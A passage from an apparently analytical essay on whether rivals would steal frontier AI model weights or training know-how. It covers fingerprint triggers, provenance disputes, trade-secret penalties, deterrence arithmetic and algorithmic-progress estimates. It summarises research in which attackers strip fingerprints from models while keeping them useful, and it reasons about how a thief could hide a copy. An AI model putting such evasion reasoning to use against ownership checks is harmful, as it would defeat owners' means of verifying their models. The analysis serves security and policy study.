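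Nearly all of that confidence comes from assuming that the ten answers are independent. At the opposite extreme, an unrelated model that gives one of the odd answers gives them all, and the chance of a false match is one in 100, more than two trillion times higher. In a less extreme and more plausible case, the odd answers come from an obscure web forum, and one unrelated developer in 1,000 happened to train on it and has a model that gives each answer 90 percent of the time. Averaged over all developers, each answer could still be as rare as one in 100, but the chance of a false match would be about one in 1,000, because almost any model trained on the forum would pass.

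False matches are a realistic worry. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that unrelated models may share public knowledge and so answer natural questions identically. Zhang and Goldstein cite recent evidence that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers even to open-ended prompts. An owner can reduce the problem by choosing the odd answers at random, so that no public text links them to the prompts, and by testing the whole set on many unrelated models. However, testing 200 unrelated models cannot establish a false-match rate of one in a trillion.

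The threshold of eight also affects how many real copies the owner catches. If each trigger still works 90 percent of the time in the stolen model, the test detects 93 percent of copies. If further training has cut that rate to 40 percent, the test detects only about 1 percent. Lowering the threshold to three would raise detection to 83 percent, but it would also raise the chance of a false match to about one in 9,000. Planting 100 triggers instead of ten would work better still, because a copy that kept 40 percent of them would give the planted answer about 40 times, compared with about once for an unrelated model.

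### Copying, distillation or resale

Even when a match can't be due to chance, it may not mean the weights were stolen, because a rival that distilled the model may have picked up its fingerprint. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint made up of patterns in how a model expresses itself within a subject area. This fingerprint remains detectable after black-box distillation, which is useful to an owner who objects to distillation, but a match doesn't show whether the rival stole the weights or distilled the model.

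Isolated triggers should do better here, because a distiller who has never sent the secret prompts has no direct examples of the odd responses to train on. Further training is less likely to erase a fingerprint that affects a large share of the model's ordinary answers, but for the same reason that fingerprint passes more easily to a distilled model. An owner might reasonably plant both kinds.

Resale, which Anthropic alleged against Moonshot and DeepSeek, is another explanation that doesn't involve stolen weights. If Anthropic sent a secret test prompt to a service that passed requests on to Claude, Claude itself might answer it. The owner can check for this by searching its own logs for the prompt.

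White-box tests separate these cases much better. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if its training started from its own random weights, so they test for copied weights rather than copied behaviour. A court or neutral expert with access to both models' weights could therefore settle cases that the models' answers leave uncertain.

### How reliable the black-box tests are

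The best recent figures for statistical tests are good but far from the trillions in the trigger calculation. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied the method from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* to 176 models. The method recognised 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The paper used it only as a first screen before a closer examination, which seems the right use. If an owner screens about 2,400 services and exactly one is a copy, the owner can expect 0.91 correct flags and one false one, so a flag is about as likely to be wrong as right.

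*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses false accusations differently, with a method that lists a model's possible relatives and limits the error rate. In a trial with 50 candidates, two of them related to the target, the method achieved 96 percent coverage of the true relatives. The lists held 2.1 models on average, so they rarely included an unrelated model.

Whether a planted fingerprint can still be detected depends heavily on what happens to the model afterwards. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three marked models of up to 8 billion weights on French conversations. Detection rates for two older schemes dropped to between 0 and 40 percent, and one of them had already failed on two of the models when the service added an ordinary English instruction before the user's prompt. The paper's new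 scheme stayed at 100 percent throughout. *iSeal* (2025), which plants an encrypted fingerprint in models of 7 to 13 billion weights, reports that 100 percent detection is feasible. *The Shape of Ownership* reports that its method survives quantisation and pruning, which removes parts of a model. Some older schemes are claimed to withstand merging, which blends the weights of several models.

| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Related models found | False matches |
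|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | 69 of 69 pairs | Set by the chosen threshold |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | A public benchmark | 100% | 1% allowed |
| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, as rerun in *Witness Overlap* | Answers | 176 models | 146 of 160 pairs | 1 of 2,400 pairs |
| *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* | Answers | 50 candidates, 2 related | 96% coverage | 2.1 models listed on average |
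| *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* | Answers and a planted signal | 3 models, up to 8 billion weights | 100% after fine-tuning | – |

The rows are not a ranking, because the collections of models differ and most of the researchers were testing their own methods. Most of the models are also far smaller than frontier models, and it is hard to say whether size makes a fingerprint easier or harder to preserve.

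Most of these experiments also assume that nobody is trying to defeat the test. *Stemma* explicitly assumes that suspect models go through normal development and that the firm running them does not adapt the model or the service to evade detection. A thief with a reputation to protect would try to evade it. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest host who has the weights and knows how the method works, but does not know the secret prompts. They made every fingerprint fail in eight of the schemes, 94 percent fail in another, and 65 percent fail in the most resistant, while the model stayed useful to ordinary customers.

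So a determined thief can often remove black-box fingerprints, even if the owner keeps the prompts secret. Developers claim that newer schemes resist such attacks. The semantically conditioned watermark, for instance, passed the hostile tests that its designers chose. But most of the ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues defeated had been described as robust, and the most resistant of them was also a form of watermark. Until outsiders have attacked the new schemes as hard, their perfect scores are weak evidence that they would withstand a competent thief.

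The attackers in that study had no other model of equal quality. A leading competitor might well have one, which would make the stolen copy easier to disguise, but such a firm also has the least to gain from the theft.

### Disputes over openly released models

Several public accusations of copying have tested these methods outside the laboratory. The clearest result came from a model's answers to unusual questions. In 2024 a team released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, without crediting MiniCPM, the model it was derived from. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the evidence included questions that asked for the modern equivalents of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Few developers would have trained a model on such material, so the questions worked like triggers, without anyone having to plant them. The team eventually withdrew the model. Nasery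 and colleagues treat the case as a success for black-box fingerprinting, though the copy seems to have been barely disguised.

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model that it said it had trained on 13 trillion tokens. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), which compared model weights and claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and trained it further. For each layer, the method takes four large tables of weights from the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, and computes the standard deviation of each. This gives four curves per model, with one point for every layer. Yoon and colleagues then measured how closely the curves of two models rise and fall together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

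The average was 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked models with a known history. Alibaba had converted one of these from an older Qwen model into the same general type of architecture as Pangu, and its curves still resembled the older model's.

Huawei denied the charge on 5 July. Its research division said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reports Huawei's claim that it trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It also notes that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the division acknowledged referring to other open-source code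 and said it had followed the relevant standards.

The evidence was suggestive but inconclusive. Pairs within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so a moderate score is weak evidence for or against descent, and each curve has only one point per layer. However, the same method found 99 percent of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. They still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

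A Korean dispute shows how a weak measure can produce a false accusation. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage had entered Solar in a government project that required models built from scratch. Ko cited a similarity of 96.8 percent in certain layers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The figure came from the LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing between layers.

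Sionic AI's own later analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, explains what was wrong with a similarity of 0.99 in those weights. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, two unrelated lists whose numbers scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first reduces the similarity to about zero. Sionic AI concluded that a score of 0.99 means nothing without a comparison with the scores of other pairs of models.

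Upstage denied copying and called a public meeting for 2 January, where it showed its training logs and checkpoints (intermediate copies of the model saved during training). Newsspace (2026) reports that these proved the company had started training from random numbers, and that Ko apologised. In response to a smaller complaint about code, Upstage said it had used parts of an open-source codebase for running the model, under a licence open to anyone, and had since corrected the attribution, according to Digital Today.

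Naver Cloud, another entrant in the same project, faced a stronger case. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the image-reading component of its model had a cosine similarity above 99.5 percent and a Pearson correlation above 98.9 percent with that of a Qwen model. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing the two lists of numbers, so the flaw in the Solar analysis cannot explain a score that high.

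Closed weights have also leaked. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It turned out to be an internal model of the French company Mistral, which had shared it privately with early users. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2, but their test could not have identified who leaked it.

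### Testing a stolen closed model

In all these disputes, strangers could run the tests within days because anyone could download the suspect model, and usually the supposed original as well. A firm that had stolen a closed model would have no reason to publish the weights, since that would give the owner the best possible evidence and every other competitor a free copy. The owner would have to test a service running on someone else's machines, and outsiders could contribute little because they would have neither set of weights.

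The owner would still have some advantages. Ten secret prompts are far harder to notice in a service's traffic than the millions of requests that distillation takes, and the owner can send them through ordinary customer accounts. The owner can also keep trying new methods for as long as the product is on sale. The thief has to keep the disguise working through every update, and working on it uses up some of the few weeks in which the copy is worth selling.

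A suspicious result alone would probably not prove theft, since the match could be false or come from distillation. But it could justify demanding the rival's weights and training records, through a court if necessary. Upstage could answer its accuser in a day because it had a record of training its model. A thief would have to forge months of logs and checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, or refuse to show any. An honest firm might also refuse because the records contain its training recipe, so showing them to a neutral expert would be safer than showing them at a public meeting.

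A rival that did little to alter a stolen model would therefore run a serious risk of being identified, especially if the owner had planted triggers in advance. The risk is much less certain for a rival that worked hard to hide the copying. None of these disputes involved a company caught selling a stolen closed model, but a well-hidden copy would not have caused a dispute.

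## Would the penalties deter a large company?

Premise 3 is that a legitimate competitor identified as the thief would face penalties that would ruin it, or at least outweigh its gains. American law allows severe penalties for stealing a trade secret, and the maximum is the same for a recipe as for weights. But a rival can often learn a recipe lawfully, whereas it can't lawfully get a closed model's weights without the owner's consent. How much the penalties deter a company from theft depends on how likely it thinks the owner is to find out.

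### What the law does about stolen weights

Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, almost any technical information can be a trade secret if it meets the tests of secrecy and value. A closed model's weights should qualify easily, since developers restrict access to them and nobody can recreate them by training another model.

A firm misappropriates a secret as soon as it acquires it, if it knows or has reason to know that someone used improper means such as theft, bribery or electronic espionage. It does not have to use the secret or pass it on. A rival that copied the weights and ran the model only inside the company would therefore be liable, just like one that sold a service based on them, although the theft would be harder to detect.

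Taking the weights could also be a crime under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, which create two offences. A commercial rival would normally commit theft of trade secrets. The other offence, economic espionage, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organisation that it substantially controls, so it does not cover a private company merely because the company is foreign. Both offences include copying a secret without permission and knowingly possessing a stolen one. Attempts carry the same maximum penalties as successful thefts, so a company could be prosecuted for a break-in that failed to get the file.

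For commercial theft, prosecutors must show that the thief meant for someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. They do not have to prove that the owner lost anything, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). It is enough that the thief was practically certain of causing the owner some disadvantage. An executive who approved using a stolen copy to improve a competing model could hardly deny knowing that this would put the owner at a disadvantage.

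| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss |
| Maximum fine for a company | $5 million, three times the secret's value to the company, or twice the gain or loss | $10 million, three times the secret's value to the company, or twice the gain or loss |

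The highest figure in each cell applies. For an expensive model, the fixed sums in the bottom row hardly matter, because the secret's value to the company includes the research and other costs it avoided. If those costs were $200 million, roughly what RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra, a court could fine the company up to $600 million.

Prosecutors may be able to add charges of computer fraud or wire fraud. A convicted thief must also compensate the victim, and the government may confiscate property gained from the crime or used to commit it. On a broad reading, that might include the machines that ran the stolen model.

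The owner can sue as well. The U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section lets a judge order the seizure of property without warning the other side, but only in extraordinary circumstances and to stop the secret from spreading. If the owner wins, the court can award damages for the owner's actual loss and any further benefit to the thief. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to three times those damages, plus legal fees.

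An injunction could hurt a rival more than damages would. A court can forbid the rival to keep using the secret and order it to take steps to protect the secret. The owner would presumably also ask the court to make the rival delete the copy, and perhaps every model the copy helped to train. The statute does not mention models trained this way, so the outcome is uncertain. If the court granted the request, the rival might have to withdraw its main product.

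The thief also cannot simply wait out the risk of a lawsuit, because the owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If a rival secretly used stolen weights in 2026 and the owner had no reason to suspect it until 2030, the owner could still sue in 2032, when the model itself would be almost worthless.

The owner might also be able to sue for copyright infringement, but the law is unsettled. American copyright law requires a human author, and although engineers design the training process, a program sets the values of the weights. Copyright would matter most after a leak, because it would survive publication, while information that has become generally known is no longer a trade secret.

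### Lawful ways to acquire know-how

The definition of a trade secret also covers methods, techniques, processes and plans, so a rival that steals a confidential training recipe risks the same maximum penalties as one that steals weights. However, the U.S. Code expressly allows reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquiring information. If two laboratories independently discover that a certain order of training stages saves compute, both may use it, even if one found it a year earlier and kept it secret.

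Theft of a technique is much harder to prove than theft of weights. Independent work cannot explain a close match between two sets of weights, but a rival could have arrived at the same technique through a published paper, a lucky experiment or the same reasoning about the same problem.

Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out how it operates. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, reports that every state's trade secret law permits it. For instance, a rival could estimate the size of a competitor's model from its speed and price. Distillation through fraudulent accounts is a harder case, because federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A company that had stolen the weight file could not excuse the theft by calling its study of the file reverse engineering.

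A rival can also hire the people who developed the recipe. Several of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids non-compete clauses in employment contracts, however narrow, unless they fit one of a few exceptions. Section 16600.5 makes these clauses unenforceable even if the employee signed them in another state, and forbids employers to try to enforce them.

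Federal trade secret law leaves employees similar freedom. An injunction under it cannot stop someone from taking a job. A court may put conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misappropriate trade secrets, not merely because of what the person knows.

Suppose a competitor hires Dr. Chen, the researcher in RAND's imaginary company who downloaded her team's training recipe. The competitor may legally pay for her judgment about which experiments are worth running. If she brings the file and her new managers knowingly use it, they commit misappropriation too. Even if she brings no document, they use improper means by persuading her to break her duty of confidence.

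Leaving the file behind would not necessarily protect her. The Justice Department believes that a memorised secret can be a stolen one. But it accepts that the criminal law does not apply to people who use knowledge and skill they developed lawfully, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It also advises prosecutors to look for physical evidence of copying, partly to answer the defence that "great minds think alike". In AI research, skill and secrets are often hard to tell apart, and much of what Dr. Chen knows falls somewhere between the two. Her sense that too much computer code in the training data makes a model worse at conversation is probably skill, while the exact percentages of each type of data in her old employer's last training run are probably a secret.

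Prosecutors also have to prove what the defendant knew, and courts disagree about how much knowledge is required. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has held that the defendant only needs to have known that the information was proprietary. In an economic espionage case, a federal trial court in California required proof that the defendant knew the information was a trade secret. Neither standard would help a manager who accepted a closed model's weights, but a manager who heard about a useful training trick in a job interview might honestly have believed that everyone in the field knew it.

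A careless owner may have trouble proving that the recipe was a secret. Courts consider whether the owner used confidentiality agreements, limited access and labelled documents. The Sixth Circuit has said that a company need not keep secrets from its own employees, so posting a recipe in a Slack channel with dozens of readers would not automatically end its protection. The rival's lawyers could still argue that the owner had not done enough to protect it. That defence is harder to make for weights, which developers usually guard more closely.

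### A disagreement about motives

The maximum penalties set by statute are not enough to tell whether executives would risk them. On 18 November 2025, the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Oliver Habryka, who runs the California non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, published a criticism of Anthropic's security commitments. He noted that Claude already ran in Amazon's and Google's data centres and would now run in Microsoft's. All three companies also develop their own AI models. He argued that if a senior executive at one of them approved the theft, a team could reach the machines, alter the access records and extract the weights.

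In the discussion that followed, Habryka estimated a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had an espionage team capable of this. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

Max Hodak, the founder of a brain-implant company, had told him on X that if the theft were discovered, Microsoft would lose far more in market value than it could possibly gain. Hodak called the theft almost certainly a felony that would send executives to prison. He also objected to treating the decision as an expected-value calculation at all, and put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

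Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also doubted that these companies had executive-backed teams dedicated to stealing from partners. He thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable than it was then.

These are personal judgments, and none of the three men cited data on past thefts to support them. Karnofsky worked for the company under criticism, but Hodak, who had no obvious stake in the dispute, was even more dismissive. Habryka's estimate also implies that deterrence will probably work in any one year. But if the risk stayed at 6 percent a year, the chance that at least one of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within five years would be about 27 percent (1 − 0.94⁵). Habryka expected the temptation to grow as more of a company's value came to depend on its models.

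They also disagreed about whether a theft would succeed. One participant replied that Amazon designs its cloud hardware so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside review had found no gaps in the design. Habryka thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could still get the weights. If he was wrong, executives would have less to gain from approving the attempt but would still risk prosecution.

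### The break-even loss

Habryka defended his view with a hypothetical case in which at least 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, stealing Anthropic's weights would make Microsoft at least 10 percent more likely to have it, and the chance of detection is below 10 percent. He did not think this described Microsoft at the time, but thought it might become realistic within months.

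Let *s* be the share of the company's value that depends on having the best model, and let *r* be the rise in its chance of having that model, here taken as ten percentage points. The expected gain from the theft is *s* × *r*, or 0.30 × 0.10, which is 3 percent of the company's value. If *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the resulting loss as a share of the company's value, the theft breaks even when

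*pL* = *sr*, or *L* = *sr*/*p*.

At a 10 percent chance of detection, the break-even loss is 30 percent of the company's value. A company that expected to lose less than that if caught would come out ahead on average. At a 50 percent chance, the break-even loss falls to 6 percent. The table also includes a case in which the theft helps much less and a case in which a company's whole value depends on its models.

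| Chance of detection | Habryka's figures (gain of 3%) | Theft adds only 2 points (gain of 0.6%) | AI-only company (gain of 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 12% | 200% |
| 10% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| 25% | 12% | 2.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.2% | 20% |

Theft probably adds less than the assumed ten points, because a stolen copy loses value within weeks and a rival can get some of the same benefit by querying the model. If theft added only two points, a loss of 6 percent would be enough to make it not worthwhile at a 10 percent chance of detection.

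A company whose whole value depends on having the best model is hard to deter. At a 10 percent chance of detection, theft would only break even if discovery wiped out the company's entire value. At 5 percent, the break-even loss would be twice what the company is worth, so no financial penalty could be large enough. A diversified company like Microsoft has more to lose from a scandal relative to what a better model would add to its value, so it should be easier to deter than an AI start-up.

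Habryka was thinking of a company that would use the stolen model to train its own but not offer the copy to customers. The owner couldn't test such a copy with secret prompts, so the chance of detection would depend on security logs, investigators and people who talk. It could well be below 10 percent, and lower than for a copy sold openly. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for open sale than for private use.

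### How much a company would lose

The statutory penalties grow with the gain, but they may still be too small to deter. Suppose a court values the stolen secret at what the thief gained, and the owner can't prove a larger loss. Civil damages could reach three times the gain, and a criminal fine could add another three times. A company that paid both in full would pay six times what it gained, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the chance of paying were more than one in six. In Habryka's example, the full penalty would be 18 percent of the company's value, well short of the 30 percent needed to deter the theft at a 10 percent chance of detection.

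Courts would probably arrive at a smaller sum, because avoided training costs are easier to prove than an effect on a share price, and they are far lower. Six times $200 million is $1.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of the value of a company worth $3 trillion. An owner that proved a large loss of sales would recover more, but in Habryka's example it would have to prove an enormous one. Most of the deterrent would therefore have to come from other consequences, such as a forced withdrawal of the company's models, lost business or prison sentences.

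Habryka's precedent was Volkswagen, which installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. After American regulators exposed the deception in September 2015, Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. Fines, settlements and other costs eventually exceeded €30 billion. The one-third fall in share value is slightly above the break-even loss of 30 percent. With Habryka's other figures, a company that expected a similar fall would lose on average if the chance of detection was 10 percent, but gain if it was below 9 percent.

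The comparison with Volkswagen may overstate the loss to a technology giant. Volkswagen was worth less than €100 billion before the scandal, so its €30 billion bill was more than 30 percent of its value. The same bill would be only about 1 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company. That is less than Habryka's expected gain of 3 percent, so the theft would be profitable even if detection were certain, provided the company kept its customers and the benefit of the stolen model.

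The Volkswagen scandal at least shows that people at a large public company will sometimes commit a crime that could badly damage it. Habryka thought they had much less to gain than Microsoft would. But one famous scandal can't show how often this happens, because we rarely hear about companies whose managers considered something similar and decided against it.

### Prison, witnesses and partners

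The calculation treats the company as the decision-maker, but executives would make the decision, and they would face prison themselves. A manager might see the company's shares rise by an average of 3 percent in return for a 10 percent chance of prosecution and up to ten years in prison. Most managers would refuse, which supports Hodak's objection to the calculation. A manager whose job depended on the next model might accept, because success would save their career and shareholders would pay most of any fine. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, but the risk of prison had not stopped the scheme.

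A large theft would also have many witnesses. RAND's OC3 class includes operations by ten experienced professionals, and perhaps ten more engineers would have to run the stolen model and use it. If each of these 20 people independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting the theft, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. To keep that chance below 10 percent, each person's chance of reporting it would have to be no more than about one in 190. Under the U.S. Code, an employee who reports the crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer is immune from trade secret liability for doing so. The engineers would also have to keep quiet for years, even after changing jobs, and some might go to work for the company whose model they had helped steal.

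A company that stole secrets could also lose partners and customers. Anthropic and many other companies pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing and keep secrets in their data centres. If one of the three stole from a customer, the other two could offer its remaining customers a safer place to go. A company that sold only AI models would have no cloud business to lose, though its customers might still leave if a court ordered it to withdraw its main model.

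Stealing know-how can be a much smaller operation than stealing weights. An engineer who changes jobs might describe a confidential recipe to one new colleague, with no other witnesses and no file to trace. If the owner could prove it, both would risk the same maximum sentence as someone who stole the weights. But the owner would have to show that the new employer had not worked out the recipe for itself.

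## Why would recipes, data practices, plans and people be worth more?

Premise 4 is that stolen know-how gives a rival more lasting value than stolen weights, with less exposure. The exposure is lower mainly because an owner can rarely prove that a rival took a technique rather than working it out independently. The greater value is harder to establish because it depends on what training costs, how soon others find the same technique, and what the rival already has.

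According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who steals a leading model's weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. Stealing an insight gives what they call a "generative advantage", because a better training method can be used in several generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A firm that stole this technique before anyone had published it would not have had a model to sell, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

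To use a stolen training recipe, a thief needs enough compute, data and engineering talent. A competing laboratory already has all three, while a lone hacker could do little with the recipe except sell it to someone better equipped. Weights, by contrast, are useful to anyone who can run them. A laboratory that trains a new model with a stolen recipe also starts from its own random weights, so white-box tests would not link the new model to the victim's weights, and the laboratory can sell it openly.

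The RAND team deliberately did not estimate what particular insights are worth. Research on training efficiency gives a rough way to do it.

### How much compute a better recipe saves

A better recipe reaches the same result with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how fast such savings accumulated across the field. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

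*E* = *A*/(*N* × e^(*uy*))^α + *B*/(*T* × e^(*vy*))^β

Here *E* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights, *T* is the amount of training text and *y* is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. A model from a later year performs as if it had more weights and more training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *T*, so reductions in the two multiply. If the number of weights needed for a given error halved every 24 months and the amount of text needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every eight.

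The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At constant chip prices, a level of performance that cost $100 million in training would cost about $50 million roughly eight months later. The estimate leaves out post-training. It also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data, but this matters little to a thief because a recipe includes both.

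Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* and related it to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute. The team estimated it from families of Meta's Llama models that share a recipe but differ in size. *b* is the quality of the recipe, so a firm that steals a better recipe raises its *b* and needs less *F* to reach the same *C*. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed to reach the same *C* therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The plausible range for this factor ran from one, meaning no improvement, to 50, depending on the Llama family.

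Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's review of such estimates, gives a best guess of ten times a year with post-training included, and an 80 percent chance that the rate is between two and 50. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a level of capability. Its headline figure of 60 times a year gives some levels more weight than others, and the median across levels is about 16 times a year.

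| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range | Saving from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 22% |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 times | – | 29% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 36% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 44% |
| MIRI, 2025 | 60 times | – | 64% |

The last column assumes that a rival's recipe is three months behind the leader's and that recipes improve at the rate shown. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *r* each year, the rival needs *r*^(1/4) times as much compute as the leader to match it. Stealing the leader's recipe would save the rival the extra compute.

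These percentages probably overstate what there is to steal, because they cover the whole field, including methods that anyone can read about. The 2024 formula also depends only on the date, so it assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any one time. If they were, no laboratory would have a recipe worth stealing. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that this assumption, which he made in one of his own papers, is clearly false. He also reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than he had estimated.

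The Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, shows how much a single secret could be worth. Its basic idea, which fits into one sentence, implied that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Ho and colleagues calculate that following it cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models. For every $1 billion that a laboratory had planned to spend on training the old way, learning the rule early would have saved $500 million to $750 million.

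### A smaller secret kept for six months

Most training tricks save far less. Suppose a rival spends $1 billion a year on training and steals a method that makes training 1.3 times as efficient. It now needs 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of the compute for the same results, which saves about $231 million a year. If the method becomes public six months after the theft, the rival gains about $115 million, because from then on it could have used the method for free anyway. In practice the rival would probably keep its budget and train better models, as if it had 30 percent more to spend.

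The saving applies only to compute that the method affects. If the $1 billion also covers experiments, and the method helps only with final training runs that take a tenth of the money, the gain falls to about $12 million. A larger budget raises the gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the cost of serving customers. If $10 billion of a budget like that went to work the method improved, six months of secrecy would be worth about $1.15 billion.

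Nine weeks of selling a good copy of a stolen model could bring in more than the $115 million gained from the method, so the comparison also depends on the risk. Suppose a copy would earn $300 million, with a 30 percent chance of a $2 billion loss, while the method has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $600 million loss. In the notation used earlier, *K* − *qM* is 115 − 30, or $85 million, and *D* − *pL* is 300 − 600, a loss of $300 million, so the method is clearly better. But if the chance of a penalty for selling the copy were 10 percent, the copy would be worth $100 million, slightly more than the method. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. For a modest trick, then, premise 4 depends on premises 2 and 3. A discovery as large as Chinchilla could be worth more than the copy even without them.

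### The cost of finding out what works

A laboratory uses most of its research compute to decide how to train its models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final training runs with research compute spending at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the computation used to train its models, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed achieved in training and the hourly price of the chips. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that covered only the runs that produced released models and left out the trial runs that prepared for them.

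| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The exact shares are uncertain, particularly MiniMax's, which depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

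The best-known confusion of the two costs involves DeepSeek's V3 model. The company reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run, and commentators often treated this as the price of building a frontier model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. They cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware also served other projects, so the difference between the two figures is not the cost of V3's research. But a rival with V3's complete recipe could have skipped much of that research.

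Stolen weights contain the benefit of that research for one model, which is why Nevo thought them so valuable. But to learn which experiments to run for the next model, a thief would need a record of past experiments, and the failures may be the more useful part. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 ideas at $5 million each and three of them work. A rival that steals only the list of 17 failures can save $85 million and the weeks that each test takes. The owner would also find this theft almost impossible to prove, because the only sign of it is that the rival did not run certain experiments.

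Failures that appear only at large scale are the most expensive to discover. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", in remarks quoted by Epoch AI. A small laboratory can test such an idea cheaply and get a promising result, but only a much larger run will show that it doesn't work at scale.

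If know-how spreads to firms behind the frontier, they should need fewer experiments and be able to put more of their compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern, but the share of compute Z.ai puts into final runs is close to OpenAI's. The two researchers consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

### Data practices and plans

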